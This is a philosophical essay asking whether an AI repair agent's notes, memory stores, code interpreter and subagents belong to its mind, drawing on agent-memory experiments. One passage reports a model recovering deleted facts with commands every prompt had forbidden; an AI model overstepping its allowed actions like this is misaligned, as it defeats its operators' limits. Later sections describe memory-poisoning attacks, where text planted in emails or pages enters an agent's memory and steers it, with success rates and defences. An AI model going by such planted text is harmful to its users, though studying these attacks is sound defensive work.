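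The agent read its store once per run, which is roughly what the experiment called for. Its instructions told it to recall when the user requested earlier information, and the user did so once. A repeat of the experiment gives better evidence that models neglect their stores, because in some runs GPT-5 nano saved the facts but never called the recall tool.

The most reliable method used no store. Agents that had to restate every constraint at the end of each reply scored 5 out of 5 in all 20 runs, because the repetition kept the facts in the context window, where the model didn't have to look for them. Over 25 turns this became expensive, costing 1.23 to 1.58 times as much as having no memory, against 1.00 to 1.26 times for the store that blocked duplicates. For this task, then, the store's advantage was its price. (Khan develops the store they tested.)

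Mainen reports a more severe failure to consult notes. In one version of his test, the pages held one-sentence encyclopedia facts about words such as "abattoir" and "acetylene", which GPT-4o-mini had almost certainly seen in training. A master index listed the sections, and each section had its own list of pages. The agent answered correctly in 90 per cent of trials with 100 entries, but in only 27 per cent with 200. In most of the trials with 200 entries, it never opened a page of content. According to Mainen, it kept generating plausible answers from its parametric knowledge until it reached its limit of 100,000 tokens. The same two-level index worked well for number-and-string pairs, and perfectly for a list of plain integers.

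In Mainen's results, the failure required both familiar content and a second level of index. He concludes that the familiar content caused it, because a model that is confident of the answer doesn't look it up. But with a one-level index, the same model answered every question correctly on the same encyclopedia content at the same size, typically after reading one page.

Accuracy collapsed at 200 entries, the first tested size at which the agent had to choose between two sections, since each section held up to 100 entries. Something about that choice may have triggered the collapse. The encyclopedia facts also differed from the other two kinds of content in more than familiarity, because Mainen filed them alphabetically under words and the others under numbers. Testing invented words with invented definitions would have separated the effect of familiarity from the effect of filing.

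Mainen also did not repeat the encyclopedia test on a newer model. His runs with GPT-5.4 used only the random pairs, which it got right every time. The failure was therefore seen only in one small model, now two years old. It shows that a model can ignore a well-organised store, but is weak evidence that current models often do.

If familiarity does contribute, the repair agent is most likely to go wrong on the tax rules in its documentation. It has to look up how the firm's bookkeeping program works, but it probably learned many general tax rules in training and could apply one from its weights without checking, even one that has since changed.

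### How often current agents look

Saha (2026), in *Delivery, Not Storage*, tested this more directly by asking a coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, to add a feature to Apache Camel, a large open-source program. The agent had a memory store with four notes relevant to the task, tools for reading it, and written guidance on using them. It worked for 114 turns and never called the memory tools.

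This was a single run, and the agent may not have needed the notes, because all 12 agents in the study completed the task, including three with no memory. Still, Otto would open his notebook at least once if he spent a whole day on something it covered.

Saha also had the harness put notes into the context window at set moments, such as when the agent first touched a particular file. In all three of these runs, the agents received notes without asking and then used the memory tools voluntarily. One opened all three listed notes within seconds. Seeing that the store contained something useful seems to have prompted the agents to look further. Saha built both the memory software and the tests, and the numbers are small, so these results are best treated as a pilot.

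A second experiment by Saha suggests that models will search hard for a fact when they know they lack it. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, read ten facts once, in a file that the experimenter then deleted. Next, it audited a long series of program files while the harness compacted its history 108 times. The ten facts were missing from 106 of the summaries. At the end, the experimenter asked for all ten. The agent recovered every one by searching the harness's session files on disk, which no one had offered it, using commands that every prompt had forbidden. Sonnet 5 may have ignored its notes because nothing in its task made it notice that it lacked a fact, but the two experiments used different models and very different tasks.

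Some agents consult their memory constantly. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes agents that played 25 games, with a separate memory store for each. In the games they won, they checked memory a median of 1.63 times per decision. The harness also inserted some memories before each turn, though only 19 per cent of stored memories ever surfaced this way. Memory use was correlated with success but may not have caused it. Still, the example shows that an agent can meet the first condition when its harness makes memory part of every turn.

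Even when a stored fact reaches the context window, the model may not act on it. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) examines 8,000 runs on programming tasks with three memory systems. Depending on the system, 51 to 80 per cent of the relevant entries the agents received went unused, and the agents' success rates were within 0.4 percentage points of the rate for an agent with no memory. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports 55 difficult episodes in which the system had retrieved the correct, up-to-date value; the agent acted on it in only 30 of them.

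These figures cannot by themselves establish that the external store is not part of the agent, though they seem to count against treating it as memory, since a belief is supposed to guide action. The same study found that agents also ignored up to half of the relevant facts in some tasks when the whole earlier transcript was in the context window, which is inside three of the four candidate cores. The figures also don't distinguish between agents doubting the entries and just missing them, which matters for the third coupling condition.

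### Who does the consulting?

Of the two conditions, Khan and Lipizzi attribute availability to the store, and consultation to how engineers have wired the loop or to the model's tendency to use its tools. The evidence mostly supports this division, though a store is less available to a model that searches it badly. The division also means that engineers can make an agent consult its store as regularly as they like without changing the model. In the alert experiment, the fast guard searched the store before every investigation, regardless of what the models did.

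Whether this counts as the *agent* consulting its memory depends on what the core includes. If the core includes the harness, the agent checks its store before it acts, and does so more faithfully than Otto checks his notebook. If the core is only the model with its context, the model doesn't consult anything. The harness either blocks its action or adds text to its input. Saha argues that adding text the model didn't request is closer to ordinary human memory, and cites research in which people remembered things spontaneously about twice as often as deliberately. On this view, a store that the model must choose to open is more like a reference book, even if its contents are identical.

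The repair agent's notes meet both conditions as long as the model follows the standing instruction to read them first. The file has only a few lines, so a single tool call brings all of it into the context window, where it remains available for the rest of the session unless the harness compacts it away. One reading each morning serves the same purpose as Otto's repeated checks of his notebook. The documentation is easy enough to search, but the agent doesn't consult it regularly, because it opens it only when the model identifies a need for it. If the model already has a tax rule in its weights, it may apply that rule without searching, and the harness would not prevent this.

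## Does an agent believe what its files say?

Twin Otto wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake, and Clark and Chalmers say he believes the museum is there. The repair agent can have a twin too. Suppose a company runs two copies of the agent, for two firms whose bookkeeping program has the same fault. On the first day, both copies find that the program rounds the tax on every line. The first copy correctly notes that the documentation requires rounding once per invoice. The second misreads the page and notes that it requires rounding on every line.

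On the second morning, the two copies have the same weights, the same standing instructions and the same words in their context windows. An engineer could confirm this bit for bit, which nobody could do with two brains. The copies differ only in one sentence of their notes files. The first copy reads its file and rewrites the faulty routine, while the second looks for the fault elsewhere. Clark and Chalmers's reasoning about Twin Otto implies that the copies had different beliefs about the rounding rule before either opened its file.

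An opponent would say that both copies start the day with the same beliefs, if they have any, and act differently because each then learns something different from its own file. Clark and Chalmers dismiss the same objection about Otto as adding a needless step, since he never questions his notebook. Their reply works for the agent only if it meets the third coupling condition, automatic endorsement, which means that it doesn't question its file either. Clark adds that Otto should trust an entry about as much as something he clearly remembers.

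### When a text contradicts the model

Researchers can test automatic endorsement by giving a model a text that contradicts its parametric knowledge. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, did this with five models and 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each model first answered a question without help, then answered it again after reading a sentence that gave a different answer. In a second version, the model's own answer appeared in the conversation as its previous reply, before the contradicting sentence. In a third version, which used 100 of the questions, the prompt included an instruction to rely on the model's own knowledge and a warning that the text might contain errors.

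| Model | Followed the text when shown it alone | After giving its own answer | When told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

How well a model knows a fact also affects whether it accepts the text's answer. After giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the text's for 95 per cent of the most obscure subjects and 71 per cent of the best known. But the instruction about which source to trust had a much larger effect on most models. When instructed to use only the document, all five models followed it every time.

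These rates partly reflect the models' ignorance. Without any text, the models answered 40 to 62 per cent of the questions correctly, so the sentence often replaced a guess. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) avoided this problem by keeping only questions that a model answered the same way however they were worded. They told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge and placed a passage beside each question. The model chose its original answer 89.2 per cent of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8 per cent when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7 per cent when the contradiction was plausible.

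GPT-5.2 therefore often failed to ignore a text when told to, whereas GPT-5.5 nearly always succeeded in Jeripity Venkata's test. The two tests used different texts as well as different models. Jeripity Venkata drew the wrong answers at random, and some were absurd, such as an Assyrian king as the father of a living American politician. Sun and colleagues used full passages, and their questions had more than one acceptable answer. A plausible passage is probably harder to ignore than a randomly chosen name.

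The second copy's mistaken note is also plausible, and the copy's weights contain nothing about this bookkeeping program that could contradict it. The copy would probably accept the note at least as readily as these models accepted the texts they saw. This also helps explain why agents leave so many retrieved memories unused. If models accept even texts that contradict their weights, the agents are more likely to have overlooked those memories than to have doubted them.

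### Following a text and believing it

A model that repeats a document's answer may only be reporting what the document says. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, propose three tests of how deeply a model believes a claim. The model should use the claim in tasks where it matters only indirectly, stick to it when challenged, and represent it internally in the same way as things the model learned to be true. They gave Llama 3.3 70B false claims, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. In one condition, they put the claim in the prompt. In another, they trained the model on thousands of documents that took the claim for granted.

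Facts in the prompt passed the first test, since the model used them when it wrote code and when it estimated quantities several steps removed from them. They did badly on the second, because the model often gave them up when another model argued against them over four turns, or when the prompt told it to reason from first principles. Under the same conditions, the model kept most of the facts from training, apart from some of the most absurd. For the third test, Slocum and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that learn to use the model's internal activity to tell true statements from false ones. The probes classified most of the prompted facts as true.

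The second test is stricter than Clark's condition, which only requires that Otto not usually scrutinise his entries. If a passer-by argued with him for long enough, Otto might stop believing that the museum is on 53rd Street, and so might Inga. The comparison with training counts more strongly against the claim that the agent believes its files. If the weights are its counterpart to biological memory, it holds what it reads less firmly than what it learned in training, and Clark requires roughly equal trust in both.

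The opponent can also point to what models write in their reasoning. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small model. The model acted on the false fact in 30 per cent of its responses. In 22 per cent of all responses, it acted on the fact and named the prompt as its source, which is the step that Clark and Chalmers consider superfluous. In only 8 per cent did it act on the fact without naming the prompt.

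But naming a source doesn't show doubt. Inga could say "as far as I remember, it's on 53rd Street" and still believe it. Most of the false facts also conflicted with things the model had learned, which gave it a reason to attribute them to the prompt. Conflict doesn't fully explain this, though. Sutradhar and Roger later trained models to treat facts in the prompt as their own knowledge, and even these models tended to name the prompt when the fact concerned an event later than their original training data. They had learned nothing that could contradict such facts. The repair agent's notes about the firm's program are similar, so it may well write "according to my notes" before it acts on them.

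After that training, when the model was asked simple questions about facts it had not been trained on, the share of answers that used the fact without naming the prompt rose from 9 to 86 per cent. Sutradhar and Roger tested only small models and expect more capable ones to be harder to convince. Even so, their result suggests that automatic endorsement comes partly from training, and that a developer could strengthen or weaken it without changing the agent's files.

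### Ranking text by its source

For security reasons, developers often train models to be less trusting of what they read. An agent's context window may contain instructions from the company that built the model, the firm that deploys it and the user, along with text from files and web pages. OpenAI and other developers train their models to rank these sources in what OpenAI calls an instruction hierarchy. The deploying firm's instructions outrank the user's, and a command inside a tool's output has no authority of its own. Developers train the model on examples in which a lower-ranked command conflicts with a higher-ranked one, and it learns to respond as if the lower-ranked command were absent.

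This training mainly concerns commands. A model could ignore an order in a web page and still accept the page's claim about a tax rate. The coupling condition concerns claims, so teaching a model to rank instructions doesn't by itself stop it from automatically endorsing what it reads. But a model that treats tool output as unverified information has reason to check claims too, even when nobody is attacking it. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) lists several causes of wrong output, including outdated information, faulty tools, and the model's own mistakes in choosing a tool or interpreting its results.

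The notes file fits awkwardly into such a ranking. The repair agent reads it through a tool call, so its own conclusion from the day before gets the lowest rank, the same as a stranger's web page. If the harness put the same sentence in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input, it would get a high rank. HERMES, one of two agents that *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studied, loads its memory this way at the start of every session. In both arrangements, the rank depends on how the sentence reached the model, not on who wrote it.

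A ranking also works only as far as the model can tell the sources apart. Dash and colleagues point out that a model processes all its input as one sequence of tokens and cannot reliably trace each part to its origin. Following the ranking is therefore a learned tendency, and a text can sometimes cause the model to depart from it.

### Text that someone else wrote

Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe what someone else had written into his notebook, but decline to give a general answer. The fourth condition suggests that he would not, because he never accepted the new entry. But if a stranger changed 53rd Street to 51st, Otto would walk to 51st Street just as Twin Otto does. It would be odd to say that a belief explains Twin Otto's walk but not Otto's identical one.

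Inga's case supports the same conclusion. If a surgeon planted a false address in her brain, most people would say that she now believed it. Clark and Chalmers note in a footnote that one could drop the past from the conditions for belief, or keep it but give most of the weight to present features. On either option, Otto probably believes the stranger's entry.

This kind of tampering is a practical problem for AI agents. It is called memory poisoning, and it means planting false or hostile text in a store that an agent will later read as its own memory. Dash and colleagues tested it on HERMES and another agent, OpenClaw, both running OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-120B. The attacker could not open the memory directly, but could place text in documents, emails or web pages that the agent would read during a task. The researchers measured how often the planted text reached the agent's memory, and how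 often a stored entry affected what the agent did in a later session.

| How the text entered memory | Stored, OpenClaw | Stored, HERMES | Stored entries later acted on, OpenClaw | Stored entries later acted on, HERMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text told the agent to save it | 18.3% | 42.7% | 44.2% | 86.3% |
| The text told the agent to save it under some condition | 67.9% | 76.0% | 13.8% | 92.8% |
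| A summary of the session included it | 45.1% | 85.2% | 11.3% | 69.9% |
| The agent judged a stated fact worth keeping | 8.3% | 64.5% | 5.9% | 42.1% |
| The agent judged a record of a past task worth keeping | 31.7% | 73.3% | 11.7% | 35.5% |
| The agent turned a finished task into a reusable procedure | Not supported | 58.3% | Not supported | 61.7% |

The repair agent's own notes come closest to meeting the fourth condition. The agent compared two calculations, read the documentation and wrote down its conclusion. This seems to serve most of the condition's purpose, although whether the agent accepted the conclusion *consciously* is unknown. But if each session is a separate agent, the agent that reads the note is not the one that accepted the conclusion. The 5,000 pages of documentation more clearly fail the condition, because other people wrote them and the agent has never read most of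 them.

Summaries are harder to classify. When the harness compacts a session, the model keeps whatever seems important. Dash and colleagues found that repetition makes a claim seem important, so a claim can enter memory without the agent considering whether it is true. Human memory may work similarly, since people sometimes come to believe things just because they have heard them often.

A stranger's text can enter memory with or without the agent's endorsement. According to Dash and colleagues, when a text contains an instruction to save it, the agent stores it without any reasoning. When the agent judges a stranger's claim worth keeping, it has endorsed that claim much as it endorses its own findings. The fourth condition therefore cannot separate an agent's own beliefs from planted ones. Otto, too, could write down a lie someone told him, and he would then believe it.

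In the table, HERMES acted on 86.3 per cent of the entries it had saved because a text directly commanded it to, but on only 42.1 per cent of the stated facts it had chosen to keep. If past endorsement affected how an agent uses its memory, HERMES should have relied more on the facts it chose to keep. The comparison is rough, because a stored command calls for action more often than a stored fact does. Still, nothing in these results suggests that the agents considered whether they had ever accepted an entry.

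### The price of automatic trust

The third condition creates a conflict between the extended mind thesis and security. The more automatically an agent accepts what is in a store, the better the store qualifies as part of its mind, and the more an intruder gains by writing to it. HERMES both stored and acted on planted text in about 43 per cent of cases, and OpenClaw in about 5 per cent, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results. HERMES saves text more readily and has its memory in context from the start of every session, which also makes that memory more like Inga's.

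OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model starts a search, so its lower figure may have little to do with distrust. Many planted entries may have had no effect because the model never retrieved them. The experiment does not distinguish these cases from ones in which the model read an entry and doubted it.

In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that closely resembles the case of the twin agents. They gave each of ten models the same tasks with and without a false entry in its memory, using 1,227 test cases. Without the false entry, the models answered correctly 94.4 per cent of the time. With it, 62.6 per cent of their answers matched what the attacker wanted. GPT-5 was the most vulnerable, at 66.9 per cent, so being more capable did not make a model safer. Removing the false entry from what the model retrieved corrected between 89 and 96 per cent of the corrupted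 answers, depending on the type of attack.

False entries did more harm when they arrived through tools or other agents than when they came from the user. We would expect the opposite if the models gave less weight to text from less trusted sources. Perhaps the models stop giving such text less weight once it is in memory, where it looks like any other entry.

Commercial assistants are vulnerable too. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), attacks planted a false memory in 24 of 25 attempts on each of ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the paper's broader tests, the whole attack, from planting the memory to changing the agent's behaviour, succeeded 3 to 74 per cent of the time when the later task was related to the planted memory, and never more than 5 per cent of the time when it was not. Success rates also depend on the test conditions. An earlier attack reportedly reached memory more than 95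 per cent of the time, but according to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), this result came from largely idealised settings.

A defender of the thesis can reply that people check their memories too. If the exhibition closes in an hour, Inga may look up the address even though she remembers it. Clark's wording allows this, since he asks only for "more-or-less" automatic endorsement. An agent could check a note that seems doubtful, or one that a high-stakes action depends on, and still meet the condition. This reply only partly resolves the conflict, because people often check a memory when it feels vague, and a planted note can be just as clear as a genuine one.

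An agent can also check a claim before storing it and trust it afterwards. People often do the same, weighing a claim when they hear it and later simply remembering it. Gao and colleagues tested a defence that compares each new entry with what the agent already has before saving it. The defence cut the attackers' overall success rate from 62.6 to 20.1 per cent and still let the agent trust whatever it later read. Past endorsement is therefore useful in practice, because it makes automatic trust safer.

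The defence worked best against single entries that were harmful on their own, cutting the attacks' success rate from 45.4 to 4.8 per cent. It was less effective when the harm came from several entries that each looked innocent (22.5 per cent) or from an entry that mattered only in a particular later situation (27.8 per cent). Checking one entry as it is written can easily miss such attacks. Ranking memories by the reliability of their source at retrieval did little by itself, leaving the overall success rate at 52.4 per cent. Combining several defences cut it to 10.7 per cent and hardly reduced accuracy on ordinary tasks.

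Dash and colleagues recommend narrower rules about what an agent may save, summaries that keep trusted and untrusted text apart, and regular checks of what the agent has saved. Filters that look for hostile commands are not enough, because the best one they tested detected 84 per cent of attacks that contained recognisable commands but only 43 per cent of those that looked like ordinary information.

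They also propose recording where each entry came from. An agent that read these labels would have beliefs about its notes as well as about the world, much as the opponent describes. That need not disqualify the notes, since Inga may also remember who told her the museum's address. But labels would not help the second copy of the repair agent, because it wrote the mistaken note itself. It would have to reread the documentation to discover the error, and if it did so every morning, it would have little use for its notes.

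## Is running code a way of thinking or a way of acting?

The repair agent doesn't have to store or believe anything for long to run code. On the first day, the interpreter calculated the tax on one invoice and stopped. Whether this calculation was part of the agent's reasoning is a question for the weakest form of the extended mind thesis, the claim about processes. The answer depends mainly on the parity principle, and the coupling conditions matter less here.

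### Turning shapes in Tetris

Clark and Chalmers introduced the principle with three people who have to judge whether a shape on a screen will fit a slot. The first turns the shape in her mind. The second can do that or press a button that turns it on the screen. The third lives in an imagined future and has a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the second person's computer. Clark and Chalmers expect us to agree that the implant's work is thinking, just as mental rotation is. They argue that the computer's work is thinking too, because it carries out the same computation as the implant, only outside the skull.

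Tetris players press a button to rotate the falling shapes so that they fit together. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) put the time for a 90-degree turn at about 100 milliseconds, plus 200 to select the button. Based on a pilot test with three players, they estimate that turning the shape mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds.

Players turned shapes more often than placing them required, which suggests that they pressed the button in order to think. Speed alone doesn't show this, since many shapes have to be turned anyway. Players also turned some shapes that had only partly entered the screen, before they could have known where to put them. They did this more often when the visible part could have belonged to several shapes, and the turn revealed the whole shape 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. A player who only wanted to position the shape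 would have no reason to treat the ambiguous ones differently.

Kirsh and Maglio call an action epistemic if its main function is to make thinking easier, such as turning a shape to help judge whether it fits. It can do this by reducing how much a person has to remember, the number of mental steps or the chance of error. They call an action pragmatic if its main function is to bring a person physically closer to a goal, such as turning a shape because it has to lie flat. Clark and Chalmers conclude that if an epistemic action helps someone reach a judgement, the process outside the head deserves part of the credit.

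### One multiplication, done twice

Suppose the repair agent has to multiply 84,739 by 6,258. Without tools, the model can do long multiplication in its chain of thought. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) breaks this into four operations: multiplying two digits, adding the carry, picking out a digit of the result, and writing it to the left of the digits already there. The model starts with 8 × 9 = 72, writes 2 and carries 7. Next, 8 × 3 + 7 = 31, so it writes 1 and carries 3. Three more steps complete the first row, 677,912. The other rows are 4,236,950, 16,947,800 and 508,434,000, and the four rows add up to 530,296,662.

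This takes twenty single-digit multiplications, and one mistake can make the answer wrong. According to *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), models multiply poorly unless they reason at length, which takes 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per calculation.

With the interpreter, the model only writes a short tool call containing "84739 * 6258" and reads the product that comes back.

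| Step | In the chain of thought | With a Python call |
|---|---|---|
| Decide to multiply the two numbers | Model | Model |
| Write down the problem | Model | Model |
| Carry the problem to the interpreter and the answer back | Not needed | Harness |
| Work out the product | Model | Interpreter |
| Use the product in the next step | Model | Model |

If the core is the model with its context, it already includes the model's own steps, without any appeal to the parity principle. Working out the product counts as reasoning when the model does it in its chain of thought, so by parity it also counts when Python does it. Python works in binary and never forms the twenty products, but this makes little difference, because someone who multiplied in her head by an unusual method would still be calculating.

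It is less clear whether the harness's step counts as thinking. A nerve that carries a signal between two brain regions is part of the system that thinks, but few people would call carrying the signal a thought. By the parity principle, the harness seems to have the same status.

Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that a person's real cognitive resources are the ones she always has with her, which would exclude a pocket calculator. They reply that people could carry calculators everywhere or have them implanted, and that what matters is a reliable connection. The repair agent has its interpreter in every session. A developer could easily remove it, but Clark and Chalmers say a memory module plugged into the brain would count as a cognitive resource while it was plugged in.

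*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that resembles the Tetris cases. Six models attempted 40 kinds of task, including arithmetic, sorting and graph problems. They got 17.21 per cent right when they reasoned in ordinary language, 17.37 per cent when they wrote a program and worked through it themselves in text, and 48.84 per cent when Python ran the same programs.

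Writing code therefore made almost no difference until something other than the model executed it. This counts against the view that code helps mainly by organising the model's own thoughts. The parity principle also applies unusually directly here, because the model and Python were executing the same program. If the model's attempt was reasoning, it would be odd to deny that Python's more accurate execution was reasoning too.

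An opponent can reply that the ability belongs to Python, since the models usually failed to execute these programs and Python succeeded. Clark and Chalmers could again compare this to removing part of a person's brain, where nobody concludes that the missing part did her thinking for her. Both sides can accept every figure in the experiment, so it can't settle the dispute. The models were also fairly small or old, and the gap between model and Python may be narrower for the best current ones.

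### Solving more problems, or solving them faster

The button that rotates shapes in Tetris mostly saves time, since players can also rotate them mentally. A code interpreter might do more than save time, since Lin and Xu (2025) offer two proofs in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* that tools let a model reach solutions it could not reach with text alone.

Their first proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary device that returns a random string of *m* bits for each new query and the same string if the query is repeated. Suppose that a solution requires one of these strings. A model with access to the oracle can look it up, while a model without access has to guess, with a 2⁻ᵐ chance of being right. If the first model writes a particular correct solution with probability *p*, the second writes it with probability *p* × 2⁻ᵐ. For a 100-bit string, this is less than one in 10³⁰.

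The proof shows the value of access to information but has little bearing on calculation. Nobody can work out the oracle's answer from the question, so asking it is more like looking up a telephone number than calculating. By contrast, a model could in principle work through any ordinary Python calculation in text, given enough tokens and no mistakes.

The second proof concerns the number of tokens. A Python loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write. Writing out every check would take at least ten million, far more than the repair agent's context window holds. For any fixed limit, some calculations are too long to write out but still short to program. For these, the program is both the faster method and the only one the model can finish. The proof applies to only one way of solving a problem at a time, though, and a model without Python might find a formula that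 makes the ten million checks unnecessary.

Lin and Xu also trained the model Qwen3-8B to use Python and tested it on 512 hard mathematics problems, with 256 attempts at each. On 15.4 per cent of the problems, the model with Python succeeded at least once while the text-only model failed every time. The reverse happened on only 1.8 per cent. Some of the gain may come from the extra training, since Lin and Xu describe the text-only model simply as Qwen3-8B, though they cite earlier research in which such training did not widen the range of problems that text-only models could solve. Each attempt was also limited to 16,384 tokens, so the result, like the second proof, concerns what models can do within a token limit.

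Tools do not remove every limit on what models can solve. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) finds that tools raised accuracy on hard puzzles by 20 to 35 percentage points. But making the puzzles larger, for example by going from five disks to seven in the Tower of Hanoi, lowered accuracy by 23 to 37 points, and tools alone did not make up for the drop. A correct general program would handle seven disks as easily as five, so the models probably failed to write one or to use its output properly. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) likewise finds that code lets models solve problems they otherwise couldn't and shortens their reasoning, but barely helps with geometry.

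The models in Lin and Xu's study used Python for more than arithmetic. One model derived a possible answer, √3, from a simple example, then used code to test other examples before trying to prove the answer by algebra. A Tetris player does something similar when she turns a shape to see whether it fits.

Running more code doesn't necessarily produce better answers. When Lin and Xu trained the model to use code earlier, its average rose from 1.3 rounds of code per problem to 3.3, but its accuracy hardly changed. For Tetris, Maglio and Kirsh's *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill* reports that players undo a larger share of their moves as they improve, but later data on players with a wide range of skill suggest that experts make fewer epistemic moves.

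Code can make the reasoning around it worse. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) tested seven models on competition problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient. Python raised the average share of correct answers from 37.8 to 43.3 per cent. But when another model compared correct solutions, it rated the reasoning in the version without Python as better in 52.4 per cent of cases. The difference is small, and two of the seven models showed the opposite pattern. A typical fault was to check many examples by computer and treat the result as a proof. Someone who checked the same examples in her head would not have a proof either, so the fault shows that the agent's thinking was poor, not that the code was outside it.

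### When one command does both

On the third day, the repair agent might run a single shell command that recalculates the tax in the two old reports, prints the new totals and writes them to the firm's live database. The command is both an epistemic action, because the printed totals help the agent check its work, and a pragmatic one, because it changes the database.

Kirsh and Maglio accept that one action can serve both purposes. A player who turns a shape into position may also recognise it sooner. They classify an action by its primary function, which is reasonable in a game where an extra turn takes a fraction of a second. For the database, the secondary function could matter more. If the new totals are wrong, the firm has corrupted records even if the agent ran the code only to see what they would be.

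The same command can also serve different purposes. An agent may run tests to check whether its repair works, or because the user asked for a test report. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) points out that the form of a tool call doesn't reveal the action's purpose. It recommends recording which decision the agent faced, what evidence the agent had before and after the action, and how the agent expected that evidence to change.

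Software can check whether an action changes anything more easily than whether it counts as thinking or acting. *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (2025) distinguishes read-only actions, which leave the environment unchanged, from write actions, which may change it. This distinction is useful to engineers, but it doesn't separate thinking from acting, because turning a Tetris piece changes the game even when the player does it only to think.

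Definitions of epistemic action also vary. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) applies the term to actions that reduce uncertainty about the environment, such as checking a car's blind spot before changing lanes. The multiplication would not count, because the product of two numbers is not a fact about the agent's surroundings. It does count under Kirsh and Maglio's definition, which includes actions that replace difficult mental work.

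Liu and colleagues include both kinds and add experiments. An agent can acquire missing evidence, put evidence into a more useful form, or probe something to see how it responds. The repair agent is experimenting when it runs the firm's bookkeeping program on a test invoice. A chemist who mixes two liquids to see what happens also performs an epistemic action, but few people would say that the reaction in the flask is part of her thinking. An epistemic action can therefore help someone think even if the outside process isn't part of their thinking.

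One could count a process as thinking if it works out what follows from information the agent already has, and as acting if it produces new information. By that test, multiplying numbers in Python is thinking and running the chemist's reaction is acting. Running a program is harder to classify, because an agent that has the source code could in principle work out what the program will do. The Tetris players' rotations are also hard to classify, because turning a half-hidden shape shows the players something they didn't know. Clark and Chalmers don't say how to treat such cases.

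A similar problem arises with memory. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) classifies changing a shared memory buffer as an action on the environment, like moving through a building or editing a software repository. It puts running code in a separate category of tool use, and leaves the model's internal scratchpad work out of its formal description. Clark and Chalmers would classify some changes to the buffer differently. They say that a Scrabble player's rearranging of her tiles to find a word is "part of thought". An agent that reorders a list of possible faults in the buffer to decide which to test first is doing much the same. If it marks a fault as solved so that another agent will stop working on it, the change is better described as an action, even though the software may record both changes the same way.

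### Animals that think with their surroundings

If thinking had to be separate from acting, much of what animals do with their surroundings would not count as thinking. Facchin and Leonetti argue in *Extended animal cognition* that if human minds extend into the world, many animal minds do too. *Portia*, a jumping spider, can reach its prey by a long detour. Before setting off, it turns its whole body to follow possible paths back from the prey, and when one breaks off, it turns to the prey again and tries another. Scientists usually count such trial and error as thinking when it happens inside an animal's head, so by the parity principle, the spider's turning should count too.

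For some animals, the same action is both epistemic and pragmatic. A mud wasp builds an entrance tube to its nest and starts to bend the tube once it reaches a certain height. If someone adds mud around the base, so that the tube looks too short, the wasp goes back to lengthening it. The wasp's next step depends on the state of the unfinished nest, so the wasp doesn't seem to need a plan in its head. A coding agent can work similarly, by running a program, fixing whatever causes the first error message, and running it again.

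Facchin and Leonetti answer the objection that the wasp is only building with the example of a child who writes out her working in a mathematics test. The written steps help her calculate and also earn her credit. If the pencil and paper are still part of her thinking, an action can have a practical purpose and also be part of thought. They also point to insects that lay their eggs in other insects and leave a chemical mark where they have already searched. The mark does not directly help them lay eggs, but it means they don't have to remember where they have been.

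This supports the view that a command can be part of the repair agent's thinking even if it also changes a database. But the argument has the form "if humans, then animals" and relies on animals having minds. Facchin and Leonetti chose animals partly because the claim that they have minds is less controversial than the same claim about robots. The wasp example therefore cannot persuade someone who doubts that a language model thinks at all. It can only show them that mixed purposes are not the reason for the doubt.

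### Asking a second model

The repair agent could also ask a second language model, often called a subagent, to search the 5,000 pages of documentation and report the rounding rule. For the main model, this is a tool call like any other. But the subagent reads and draws conclusions much as the main model does. If the main model's work is reasoning, so is the subagent's, and it is hard to say whose reasoning it is.

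Clark and Chalmers see no reason in principle why one person's mental states could not be partly made up of another's. In an unusually interdependent couple, one partner might do for the other what the notebook does for Otto. A waiter could hold a regular customer's beliefs about favourite meals, and a secretary, accountant or collaborator could hold other beliefs. They consider a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility central.

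The subagent is accessible, because the main agent can call it whenever it needs to. The main agent also relies on the subagent, since it hasn't read the documentation itself. It may well trust the subagent's report too, as the models Gao and colleagues tested often trusted false memories from other agents.

The partner and the waiter remember things from one day to the next, but many subagents start with only the text they receive and lose their context after they report. They can take part in the search, but they cannot remember the rounding rule for the main agent overnight. A subagent that kept its own notes and answered questions every day would be more like the secretary.

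The main agent also sees only the subagent's report of the search. Liu and colleagues warn that a summary can omit a claim's source, hide disagreements or remove details, and that the receiving agent cannot recover this information by thinking harder. Suppose the subagent finds two pages with different rounding rules and reports only one. If the main agent had done the search itself, both pages would have been in its context window. It can ask the subagent a follow-up question, but only if something in the report suggests a problem.

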